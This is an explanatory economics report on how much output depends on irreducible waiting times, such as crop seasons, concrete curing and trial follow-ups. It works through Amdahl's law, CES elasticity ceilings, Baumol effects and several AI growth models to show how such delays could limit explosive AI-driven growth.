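# Estimates of the share of economic output gated by irreducible calendar time

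## What it means for output to wait on the calendar

Some production takes a minimum amount of time no matter how much anyone spends on it. Winter wheat sown in October is ready to harvest the following summer. Concrete takes days or weeks to harden. A trial that measures whether patients are alive two years after treatment lasts at least two years.

How much of the economy works this way matters for forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth. The forecasts of fastest growth assume that machines will take over human work and do it faster, more cheaply and in far greater quantity. But doing farm work faster does not make wheat ripen sooner. If a large part of output depends on such waits, and the rest of the economy cannot do without that output, growth will be slower than the speed of the machines suggests. No statistical agency measures this share of output,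 and researchers have not agreed on a figure. They rely on proxies: parameters in growth models, classifications of industries, delays added to tables of who buys what from whom, records of how long real projects took, and expert judgement.

The forecasts at stake are for growth far above historical rates. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

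Binder's estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is well past that threshold. Using US government data on what each industry buys from every other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. This is a maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest steady growth an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything it made. Trammell and Korinek also find, across a range of growth models, that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically.

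Others doubt it, partly because of the time some processes take. *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023) is a written debate on the question. Besiroglu, an AI researcher, opened with a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI can do most human tasks. Clancy, an economist, put it at 10% to 20% because of what he called "a billion little bottlenecks", including plants that have to grow and diseases that have to progress before anyone learns whether a treatment worked. He did not think any one bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, so his case rested on their combined effect.

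### Biology, physics and law

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Jones quotes the passage at the head of a paper on the economics of AI. For some tasks, being smarter shortens the time needed only down to a certain duration. In this report, calendar-gated activity means activity that takes a minimum stretch of time that more labour, capital or intelligence cannot shorten.

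The minimum can be biological, as with the wheat, or physical, as with cement, which needs time to react with water and harden. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), keeps the curing time for precast concrete at two weeks even in a scenario where robot crews work around the clock and most factory production cycles run three times faster. Farming and forestry speed up by only a fifth in that scenario.

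The law can also set a minimum wait. The California Environmental Quality Act gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft environmental impact report. A developer cannot shorten that minimum by writing a better report or hiring more lawyers.

Calling such minimums irreducible is meaningful only if the technology and laws are specified. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut sintering, the heating of a powder until it fuses, from between two and six hours to ten minutes. An earlier estimate of two hours as the physical minimum would therefore have been wrong by a factor of twelve. Some waits can also be avoided altogether. This is part of what Besiroglu hopes for with drugs, cars and rockets, where good enough simulation would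 make some tests unnecessary. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately exclude that possibility, arguing that nobody can predict or quantify it well, and estimate only how far AI could speed up the methods biomedical researchers use now.

Legal minimums are even easier to change, since a legislature can repeal them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets all regulatory time to zero in its fast scenario, which is reasonable for a study of what is physically possible but not for a forecast of what will happen in California. Irreducible delay here therefore means the waiting time that remains after all avoidable waiting is removed, under a stated technology and set of laws. Two analysts who assume different technology or laws can both be correct in reporting different irreducible delays for the same building site.

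### Other reasons output is slow to arrive

Many delays that people explain by saying "things take time" have nothing to do with the calendar in this sense. You can tell by asking what would make the output arrive sooner.

Better AI can remove some bottlenecks. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese very quickly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works. Assembly is then a serious bottleneck, but a capable enough robot removes it, because the step has no significant minimum duration.

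Sometimes producing more requires more material, land or energy, and waiting does not help. Waiting does not replenish an exhausted mine, for example. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such limits as a separate objection to explosive growth and try to quantify it. Buildings and other development cover around 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly two orders of magnitude of expansion. Any dispute over that estimate is about quantities rather than time. Both kinds of limit apply to farming, where the season sets how long a crop takes and the acreage limits how much can be grown.

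Very often, more capacity would shorten the wait, because the wait is a queue. The order books for large power transformers run to several years, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the time needed to make one at three months; the rest of the wait is for earlier orders to be filled. A ship's hull takes about twelve months to build, but the backlog is years long. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers spend only about six hours on each review in a round. Counting the whole wait as irreducible overestimates the irreducible part, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

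It is not always clear whether a delay is irreducible. Clancy suggests that an AI system in a robot body might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because that is how fast the job produces examples to learn from. This might be a shortage of data, which a thousand robots would fix by sharing what they learn. But if the robot has to learn how a roof holds up over ten winters, the delay might be irreducible.

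### Twelve-year whisky

Suppose a distillery fills 1,000 barrels a year and bottles each one after twelve years. Ignoring evaporation, it bottles 1,000 barrels a year and keeps 12,000 in the warehouse. It then doubles its stills and fills 2,000 barrels a year. For the next twelve years, it still bottles only 1,000 barrels a year while the warehouse stock grows to 24,000. After that, it bottles 2,000 a year.

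Arguments about bottlenecks often confuse latency with throughput. Latency is the time from starting one unit of work to finishing it, which in this example was twelve years both before and after the expansion. Throughput is the number of units finished per year, and it doubled because the distillery aged more whisky at once. The distinction also matters in measuring AI's effect on laboratories. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that robotic systems speed up chemical synthesis and screening mostly by running many samples in parallel and never stopping, so a large reported "speedup" may leave the duration of any single experiment about the same.

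So a delay makes the whisky late and expensive, but does not cap the amount. It is expensive because the money spent on filling the barrel could have earned a return elsewhere. At 5% interest, £1,000 spent on a barrel has to bring in about £1,800 after twelve years, a mark-up people pay without much complaint. In an economy where capital doubles every year, the barrel and the cellar would be the same, but the distiller could have turned that £1,000 into about £4.1 million over the same twelve years by investing it elsewhere.

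A factory's construction lag is the time between committing materials to it and its first useful output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital goods at today's 5% return. If capital doubles yearly, the same lag multiplies the cost by four. The present-day cost of delay is therefore a bad guide to how much delay would matter in a fast-growing economy.

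A similar effect appears on the output side. If the number of barrels the distillery fills doubles every year along with everything else, the number it bottles eventually doubles every year too. But the barrels it bottles in any year were filled twelve doublings earlier, so it bottles one barrel for every 4,096 it fills. Slow goods can grow as fast as the rest of the economy while remaining far behind it.

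Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the same mostly holds when the slow process feeds back on itself, as when AI systems help to build their successors. Ord distinguishes the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, from the doubling time. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If each trip multiplies capability by more than the one before, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, and growth is then faster than exponential. A fixed generation time does rule out the growth to infinity at a definite date that some simple models predict, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

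*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a matching result for a model in which new ideas improve the research workforce only after a deployment delay. Any delay, however short, prevents the level of technology from becoming infinite in finite time. If returns to research are strong enough, though, technology still grows extremely fast. In the long run it might, for example, roughly square once per delay, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. These results are about equations, and no one expects a real process to follow them for long, but they do show that a minimum delay doesn't imply slow growth.

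Whisky is simpler than much research in one respect, because no barrel depends on how another turned out. Research steps often do depend on earlier results. Clancy describes the process as theorising, testing the idea against reality, and theorising again. A problem that needs five rounds of year-long tests takes five years, however many tests run side by side in each round. Besiroglu replies that running more tests per round can reduce the number of rounds. For instance, engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at nearly the same time, instead of launching one, seeing it blow up and trying again the next year, as they do now. This is wasteful, but a rich economy short of time could afford it. Some trade-off of this kind does seem to exist, though how good it is will vary by field. Neither side of the debate had measurements, and Clancy called the reply speculative.

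### How tightly the rest of the economy depends on the slow part

If twelve-year whisky became thousands of times more expensive than gin, most people would presumably drink gin, but builders could not leave out foundations after a similar price rise. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which compares a change in the inputs' relative price with the resulting change in their relative use. If the slow input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the fast one and users cut the ratio of slow to fast by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If they cut it by 2%, the elasticity is 2.

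If the elasticity of substitution is above one, users drop the slow input quickly enough that its share of spending shrinks, and its slowness soon stops mattering. If the elasticity is below one, they cut back too little to offset the higher price, so the slow input takes a growing share of spending. The supply of the slow input then also sets a ceiling on total output. That ceiling can rise over time as more of the slow input arrives, as with the distillery, but the fast inputs cannot raise it by themselves. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

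### Three numbers that all get called "the share"

People who ask what share of the economy waits on the calendar may have any of three quantities in mind.

One is the output share, the fraction of GDP (value added) that calendar-gated activity produces. It depends on prices as much as on waiting. Centuries ago farming made up a very large part of GDP, and in rich countries it now makes up a small part, even though crops still take a season to grow. Davidson's explanation is that farm productivity rose until people had enough to eat and additional food lost most of its value, so food became cheap and farming's share fell. The share of whatever remains slow after AI has made everything else cheap could instead rise, and Clancy expects that it might.

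Another is the elapsed-time share, the fraction of a project's total duration that is irreducible delay. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project that includes three months of biological waiting, such as for cells to grow, so the share is about 8%. They then suppose that future AI does the 24 months of thinking a hundred times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The project shrinks to 3.6 months, and the same three months of waiting are now 83% of it. A high elapsed-time share may therefore simply mean that everything else has become faster.

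The last is the growth loss from delay, the fall in an economy's growth rate when a modeller adds delays to a model that had none. Under one set of assumptions in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adding a lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures lowers the maximum self-reproduction rate from 0.70 to 0.59 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to about 14.

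None of these can be converted into another. The 83% describes a project that has become ten times faster, so it is not a share of GDP and does not imply that growth falls by 83%. A large share of output can also be delayed without slowing growth much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves consumer goods out of its calculation because factories do not need them to build more factories. In that calculation, even if twelve-year-old whisky made up a tenth of GDP, the time it takes to age would not reduce growth.

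Construction, by contrast, accounts for 4.7% of US output today, but its delays hold up every industry that needs a building. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that structures account for most of the slowdown caused by lags. At present prices, construction's share of output rises to 19.5% in the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Because those prices would not last, Binder measures growth in physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

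## The arithmetic that turns a waiting share into a growth forecast

Suppose a project takes 100 days and ten of them are irreducible delay. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 11. However fast AI works, the project still takes at least ten days, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

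Let f be the share of a project's elapsed time spent waiting before anything speeds up, and suppose the rest of the project goes k times faster. The new duration is f + (1 − f)/k of the old one, so the speedup is 1/(f + (1 − f)/k). As k grows, (1 − f)/k approaches zero, so the speedup approaches 1/f. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer programs in 1967.

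| Elapsed-time share (f) | Speedup if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speedup if the rest goes 100 times faster | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a biomedical project in which biological waiting takes three of the 36 months, so speeding up everything else can make the project at most 12 times faster. The AI they assume already makes it ten times faster, so even infinitely fast AI would add only another 20%. If waiting took 1% of the elapsed time, doing everything else a hundred times faster would make the project about 50 times faster, half the maximum of 100.

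The law assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. If the builders can wire one floor while the concrete on another hardens, f should include only the days when the concrete alone is delaying the project.

### From one project to a whole economy

An economy can usually shift somewhat towards things that need less waiting, even though a single project can't skip its slow steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) formalizes this for AI automation. Each firm in the model needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but under some additional assumptions the firms add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution between zero and one. The result holds for any value in that range, so it can't be used to choose one.

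Economists usually model this with a constant-elasticity (CES) function, which assumes that inputs are equally easy to swap however scarce one of them becomes. Let G be the output of calendar-gated activity and U the output of everything else, and set both to 1 today. Total output Y is then

Y = [s·G^(−m) + (1 − s)·U^(−m)]^(−1/m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ.

Here s is today's output share of gated activity and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below one, m is positive.

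If G stays at 1 while U rises without limit, U^(−m) falls to zero, the second term disappears, and Y approaches s^(−1/m), which equals s^(−σ/(1−σ)). This is the upper limit on total output, as a multiple of today's.

| Output share of gated activity (s) | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 5 | 125 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |
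| 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The middle column matches the ceilings from Amdahl's law because m equals 1 when σ is 0.5, which makes the two formulas identical. This match is not evidence that the true elasticity is 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the same ceiling to ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and left the rest unchanged. Their slow tasks are ones that people still do, but the formula is the same whatever makes a task slow. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. They also try a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for all the work people could do remotely on a computer. Making that work infinitely productive multiplies output by 1.14 at an elasticity of 0.25, by 1.5 at 0.5, and by 3.4 at 0.75.

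Most of the gain comes from removing the last few slow activities. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the slow share from 50% to 40% raises the ceiling only from 2 to 2.5, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 to 100. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will therefore be delayed until the vast majority of such "weak links" are gone.

An economy could take a very long time to get near the huge numbers in the right-hand column, so they are not forecasts. Suppose gated activity is 10% of output and everything else becomes a hundred times more abundant. At an elasticity of 0.25, output reaches 2.2 times its starting level, which is practically the ceiling. At 0.75, it reaches 39 times, far short of the ceiling of 1,000.

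### Ten years of growth at 30%

An economy that grows by 30% a year for ten years ends up 13.8 times as large. If gated output stays fixed, the ceiling must be at least 13.8 for this to happen. The largest gated share, s, that allows it is about 0.04% of output at an elasticity of 0.25, 7% at 0.5, and 42% at 0.75.

So a forecaster who is sure that gated activity makes up 10% of output still can't say whether ten years of explosive growth are possible. Growth of 30% a year would reach the ceiling after about three years at an elasticity of 0.25, nine years at 0.5, and 26 years at 0.75. These are upper limits, because output could reach the ceiling only if the rest of the economy became infinitely productive.

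The elasticity therefore matters at least as much as the share. With a 10% share and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 10. Cutting the gated share a hundredfold, to 0.1%, would raise the ceiling to 1,000, but so would raising the elasticity to 0.75. Measuring the share to the nearest percentage point would do little to narrow the forecast if the elasticity were still a guess.

People can also agree about how much AI would raise output while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind the figure. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes the writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and they suggest that the economy might only double in size. The CES formula gives that doubling if construction starts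 as about an eighth of the economy with an elasticity of 0.25, half with 0.5, or three-quarters with 0.75. Ramani and Wang note that the exact number depends on how demand for each product responds to prices and incomes.

### Why the slow part takes a growing share of spending

The ceiling limits the level of output, so approaching it gives a one-off gain. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as gated output, which does not grow in this calculation. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti describe how, if machines can never do 5% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. At an elasticity of 0.25, output rises 2.7-fold before growth slows. That would take four years at 30% annual growth, or 34 years at today's 3%.

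The slow part becomes expensive well before growth stops. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why, using live music as an extreme example. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and there is no good way to perform it with less. If factory productivity keeps rising and wages rise with it, musicians' pay has to keep up or they will leave for factory work. The cost of a concert therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner, which is known as the Baumol effect.

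If buyers can easily do without the slow product, they buy less of it and the industry shrinks, as Baumol thought had happened to hand-made furniture. If they insist on buying slow and fast products in the same proportions, more and more workers have to move into the slow sector, and growth falls towards zero.

Baumol's equations show how this would look in a fast-growing economy. Suppose 10% of workers start in the slow sector, productivity in the other sector rises by 30% a year, and people keep buying the two products in the same proportions. Total output grows by 26% in the first year, 10% in the eleventh and 1% in the twenty-first. The slow sector employs 61% of workers by the end of the tenth year and 95% by the end of the twentieth. Output approaches but never reaches ten times its starting level.

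The gated share of spending rises in the CES calculation too. If gated output stays fixed, the share is s·Y^m when total output has grown to Y times its starting level. At an elasticity of 0.5, a share that starts at 5% reaches 69% when output has grown 13.8-fold. The ceiling is the level of output at which the share would reach 100%.

There is decent evidence for the general mechanism. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found that prices and real output in technologically stagnant US industries rose and fell, respectively, relative to the rest of the economy from 1948 to 2001. The reverse seems to have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below one would produce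 this result, because the abundant input becomes so cheap that it earns a smaller share. But neither finding isolates industries that are slow because of the calendar, which may have a different elasticity.

### Why GDP shares mislead for large changes

Hulten's theorem, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, holds that a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output by the same percentage multiplied by the industry's sales relative to GDP. Delays that slightly reduce productivity in an industry with sales equal to 1% of GDP would therefore have little effect on total output. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology accounting for a fifth of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

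The rule fails for changes as large as those in these forecasts because the shares change too. Suppose ungated activity is 90% of output and becomes a hundred times more productive. Its share falls as it gets cheaper, so total output rises 9.2-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.2-fold at 0.25, compared with 63-fold if the share stayed at 90%. If the industry with 1% of GDP cannot increase its output at all, the whole economy can grow to at most 4.6 times its present size at an elasticity of 0.25.

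The rule would be exact for changes of any size if the elasticity were one, as in the Cobb–Douglas function that many economic models use, because spending shares would never change. A fixed gated sector would then slow the growth of total output but not cap it. If that sector took 10% of spending, total output would grow at about nine-tenths of the rate of everything else.

*The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) compares the two cases in a model of how US industries supply one another. In 10,000 simulations, good and bad productivity shocks hit individual industries and average out to zero. If every elasticity is one, the effect on overall productivity also averages zero. With estimated elasticities, which are below one in 86.2% of sectors, the average effect is a loss of 2.3% a year. A bad shock to a bottleneck industry does a lot of damage because its customers can't easily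 switch, while a good shock helps less because customers still need their other inputs.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, developed the more general theory, in which the effect of a large change depends on elasticities, links between industries, and returns to scale, as well as on the industries' sizes. The CES formula used here has only two sectors and one elasticity, and it assumes that the elasticity stays constant while the economy grows many times over, something nobody has observed. If slow goods became a thousand times more expensive, people would have strong reasons to invent substitutes, which would make the long-run elasticity higher than estimates based on ordinary price changes.

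### What changes if more of the waiting happens at once

All the ceilings so far depend on gated output being fixed, but often it isn't, as the distillery's expansion showed. The CES ceiling rises in proportion to gated output, so doubling throughput doubles the ceiling, even though latency stays the same.

Computer scientists had a similar argument about Amdahl's law. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people tend to use a more powerful computer to solve bigger problems instead of running the old ones faster. If a 100-processor machine spends 10% of its time on steps that can't be split among processors, it still does about 90 times as much work as a single processor would in the same time. Amdahl's law correctly limits how soon a given job can finish, but it does not limit how much work gets done in a given time.

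Growth depends heavily on whether workers and equipment can move into the slow sector. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected AI's productivity gains in 65 US industries over the next decade and found a small Baumol effect if resources could move freely or if the elasticity was high enough. The supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* shows that, in a competitive economy, growth would be even slower if workers could not move into stagnant industries, although economists often describe that movement as what slows growth. Without it, the extra output from the fast industries would be worth less and less, while the products people wanted from the slow industries would remain scarce.

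The appendix's model has a single type of labour and implies a much higher ceiling than the model with fixed gated output. As everything else comes to need almost no labour, nearly the whole workforce can move to the slow sector. A sector that began with a tenth of the workers then produces ten times as much, which makes the ceiling ten times higher. It is about 22 at an elasticity of 0.25, 100 at 0.5 and 10,000 at 0.75.

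But extra workers in a calendar-gated sector produce nothing extra until the wait is over. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year from now on, and gated producers also start 30% more units each year. With a two-year wait, gated output stays flat for two years and then also grows by 30% a year. The ratio of total output to gated output rises to 1.69 times (1.3 squared) its current level and stays there. The ceiling has to be at least 1.69 instead of 13.8, which allows a much larger gated share. The table gives the largest share consistent with ten years of 30% growth.

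| Length of the wait | Largest gated share at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 77% | 92% |
| 2 years | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| 5 years | 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10 years or more | 0.04% | 7% | 42% |

The bottom row repeats the limits for fixed gated output, because nothing extra started today arrives within the ten years. In the other rows, this constraint would allow 30% growth to continue past the tenth year. Producers could do better than the table if they anticipated the boom and started more units early, or if they expanded faster than 30% a year at the beginning. They would do worse if they waited to see whether the demand was real.

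For waits of weeks or months, then, there is fairly little reason to worry about a ceiling. A concrete plant can pour more slabs and leave them all to harden at once. Running more waits in parallel requires more space and materials, but those don't seem scarce enough yet to prevent it. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not appreciably rising.

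The case is stronger where something besides time is in fixed supply. More fields of wheat need more land, and more trials need more patients with the disease. Trammell and Korinek point out that any fixed input the economy can't easily replace will eventually hold back output, even with full automation, and its share of income will rise towards 100%. That limit could be a long way off for land in general and quite close for patients with a rare cancer.

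Research is harder to judge because it is unclear how much of it can run in parallel. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone could accelerate growth if research is highly parallelisable, but that growth might otherwise stay bounded. When each round of tests depends on the last, as in Clancy's objection, the rounds count as one long wait. At an elasticity of 0.25, the economy could grow by 30% a year for a decade only if activity that depended on five successive rounds of a year each made up no more than about 2% of output.

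## What calibrated growth models use in place of a measured share

Growth models of advanced AI rarely include how long tasks take. Most specify a fraction of tasks that machines cannot do and an elasticity that sets how easily other tasks can substitute for them. A task may belong to that fraction because robots are too clumsy for it or because it takes two years no matter who does it, and the equations treat both cases alike. Economists calibrate these models by choosing numbers to match data or earlier estimates, but none of the main models takes its numbers from measured waiting times.

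### Elasticities borrowed from capital and labour

Erdil and Besiroglu published their review in 2023 and revised it in 2024, before most of the other models appeared. They assessed nine objections to explosive growth and gave each a rough probability of being decisive. They rated regulation "unlikely" (10% to 33%) to block explosive growth, and gave the same rating to shortages of inputs that reinvestment cannot quickly expand, such as land, energy and perhaps capital. They rated fundamental physical limits, such as the speed of light, "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) to block it. They considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI becomes able to replace human workers broadly.

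None of these ratings is an estimate of delay. They used "regulation" to mean restrictions on training and using AI, not the months a builder waits for a permit. They discussed waiting under scarce inputs, where they allowed that accumulating capital might have "intrinsic timescales". They began with a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, extrapolating from how rarely bottlenecks seem to have appeared since the agricultural era. They then lowered it, partly because China had sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, and explosive growth would need only double that peak rate. This argument relies on the precedent of an economy that was catching up with technology other countries already had.

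They also used the CES formula to calculate how much output could rise if some tasks stayed with humans. If AI can never cheaply do 10% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output could rise 100-fold once workers move into those tasks. If people insist that humans do 25% of tasks and the elasticity is only a third, output could still rise eightfold. For plausible elasticities, they cited a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from Knoblach and colleagues, who pooled many estimates of how easily the US economy substitutes capital for labour.

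Later models simulate growth year by year, but they still need this number. *GATE* (2025), an interactive simulation from the research group Epoch AI, models how investment adds computing power, which automates tasks and raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A single constant sets how easily one labour task can replace another. Epoch AI set its default by converting both ends of the range Erdil and Besiroglu used into the model's form and averaging them. The result corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61.

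Users can set it anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. Suppose a tenth of tasks stay at their present level while AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. By the model's formula, the economy's combined labour input can then rise at most 1.6-fold at the lowest setting, 35-fold at the default and 100,000-fold at the highest. The range for output is also very wide, though output rises by less than labour input unless capital keeps pace.

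Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, the central estimate in another survey of capital–labour elasticities, by Gechert and colleagues. With the same tenth stuck, output could then rise only 2.7-fold. They also argue that such estimates are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as shift spending between existing ones, and the estimates capture both responses. If that is right, *GATE*'s default is too high, because Epoch AI applies a capital–labour estimate directly to tasks.

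Both surveys concern how readily firms replace workers with machines, so it is unclear what they imply about waiting. Replacing workers could be easy in an industry whose slow product nobody can do without, or hard in one whose customers would buy something else.

*GATE* has two other settings that could represent slow activity. One is an input in fixed supply, such as land, which Epoch AI leaves out by default. At its largest setting, a tenfold rise in all other inputs raises output only fivefold. Because the elasticity of substitution between this input and the others is one, it slows growth but doesn't cap output.

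The other setting determines where workers go when AI takes over their work. By default, they move immediately to tasks AI cannot yet do. The alternative ties every worker to one task, so the workforce on each task grows only with population, by 0.25% a year. Epoch AI describes this as extremely conservative, and for most jobs it probably is. It fits ageing whisky better, at least until the extra barrels have matured. If a tenth of tasks cannot be automated, letting workers move freely raises the ceiling on labour input from 35-fold to about 345-fold.

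Epoch AI lists other omissions, including laws that reserve jobs such as judge and lawyer for humans, the cost of gathering data from physical experiments, and richer links between goods that are easy and hard to automate. It also notes the omission closest to calendar-gated activity, which is that some steps in training very large AI systems have to happen in sequence, so adding hardware does not speed them up.

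### Asking ChatGPT what machines already do

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure automation instead of assuming it. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector of the US economy they studied and to estimate how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals. Averaging over tasks puts the automated share of the private business sector at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

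The two economists call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it to see how consistent the answers are. With ChatGPT's figures, machines have been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If automation went half as fast as those figures imply, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points, leaving little evidence that machines improve much faster than people.

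The projection assumes a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some output pays for research, and research improves the machines. In the version that extends past trends in US business, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a second version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060.

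These are preliminary numbers from March 2026, and the slow version is closer to the fast one than the growth rates suggest. Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in one number:

Φ ≈ [p + x/(1 − σ)] / g

Here p is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), g is output growth (3%), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about one in the business version (0.95 in the full model) and about two in the computer version.

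Raising σ to 0.5 in this formula brings the business version to 1.3, which is explosive. Lowering σ to 0.1 brings it down to 0.8, and halving the automation rate brings it down to 0.6. A proper test would refit the rest of the model each time, but the slow projection seems to depend on an elasticity that other economists set higher. Even with a higher elasticity, the explosion could be a long way off. At 0.95, the model's eventual growth rate is 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that the change barely shows this century.

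The model has no delay between paying for new capital or ideas and putting them to use. The lists of tasks also leave out waiting, because the instructions to ChatGPT required that every task be something a person could in principle do. A distillery's list could include filling barrels but not the twelve years they spend in a cellar, so a distillery with robots at every station would count as fully automated.

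In the version closest to a permanent wait, 3% of tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti chose 3% to illustrate the possibility, not from evidence. Growth in that version eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the business projection, however, the 3% limit makes no visible difference for the first 75 years, because a small share of tasks that machines can't do begins to matter only when nearly everything else has become abundant.

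### Research, and the very long run

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks what AI could do for a single field of research, such as cancer drugs or software. (Charles Jones is Tonetti's co-author.) The answer depends on three things: the share of research tasks that AI and other machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how badly weak results on one task hold back the whole project.

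For the last of these he mostly uses a value that corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. This is roughly the median of the estimates he and Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of fields in their work on teams of scientists and inventors. Those estimates rest on differences between the people in a team. They may not apply to differences between people and machines, and are even less likely to apply to the time an experiment takes, but they are at least evidence about research.

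About two thirds of research spending goes on people. If machines became infinitely good at everything the other third pays for, progress would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third buys buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covered only half of the third, progress would go at most 1.44 times as fast. Automating human tasks as well has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI covered the whole third and also did a quarter of the research tasks people now do, progress could go four times as fast, and if it did 90% of those tasks, 225 times as fast.

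Jones also calculates that, at his main setting, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however clever it is. With a somewhat weaker bottleneck, equivalent to an elasticity of two thirds, about 30% is enough. He expects the share to vary a lot by field, with pure mathematics near one end and drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up so much of the work, near the other.

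The model doesn't account for how long experiments take. Progress at any moment depends on what laboratories spend at that moment. The model also lets a laboratory move its budget freely, so when AI makes analysis nearly free, the savings go to whatever is still slow. This is reasonable when the money is used to hire technicians. If the slow step is a two-year follow-up, however, the money can pay for more patients but can't shorten the trial.

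Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks much further ahead, to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, delivering goods, and advancing science, has to expand if output is to grow without limit, or else become infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay the same size without stopping growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

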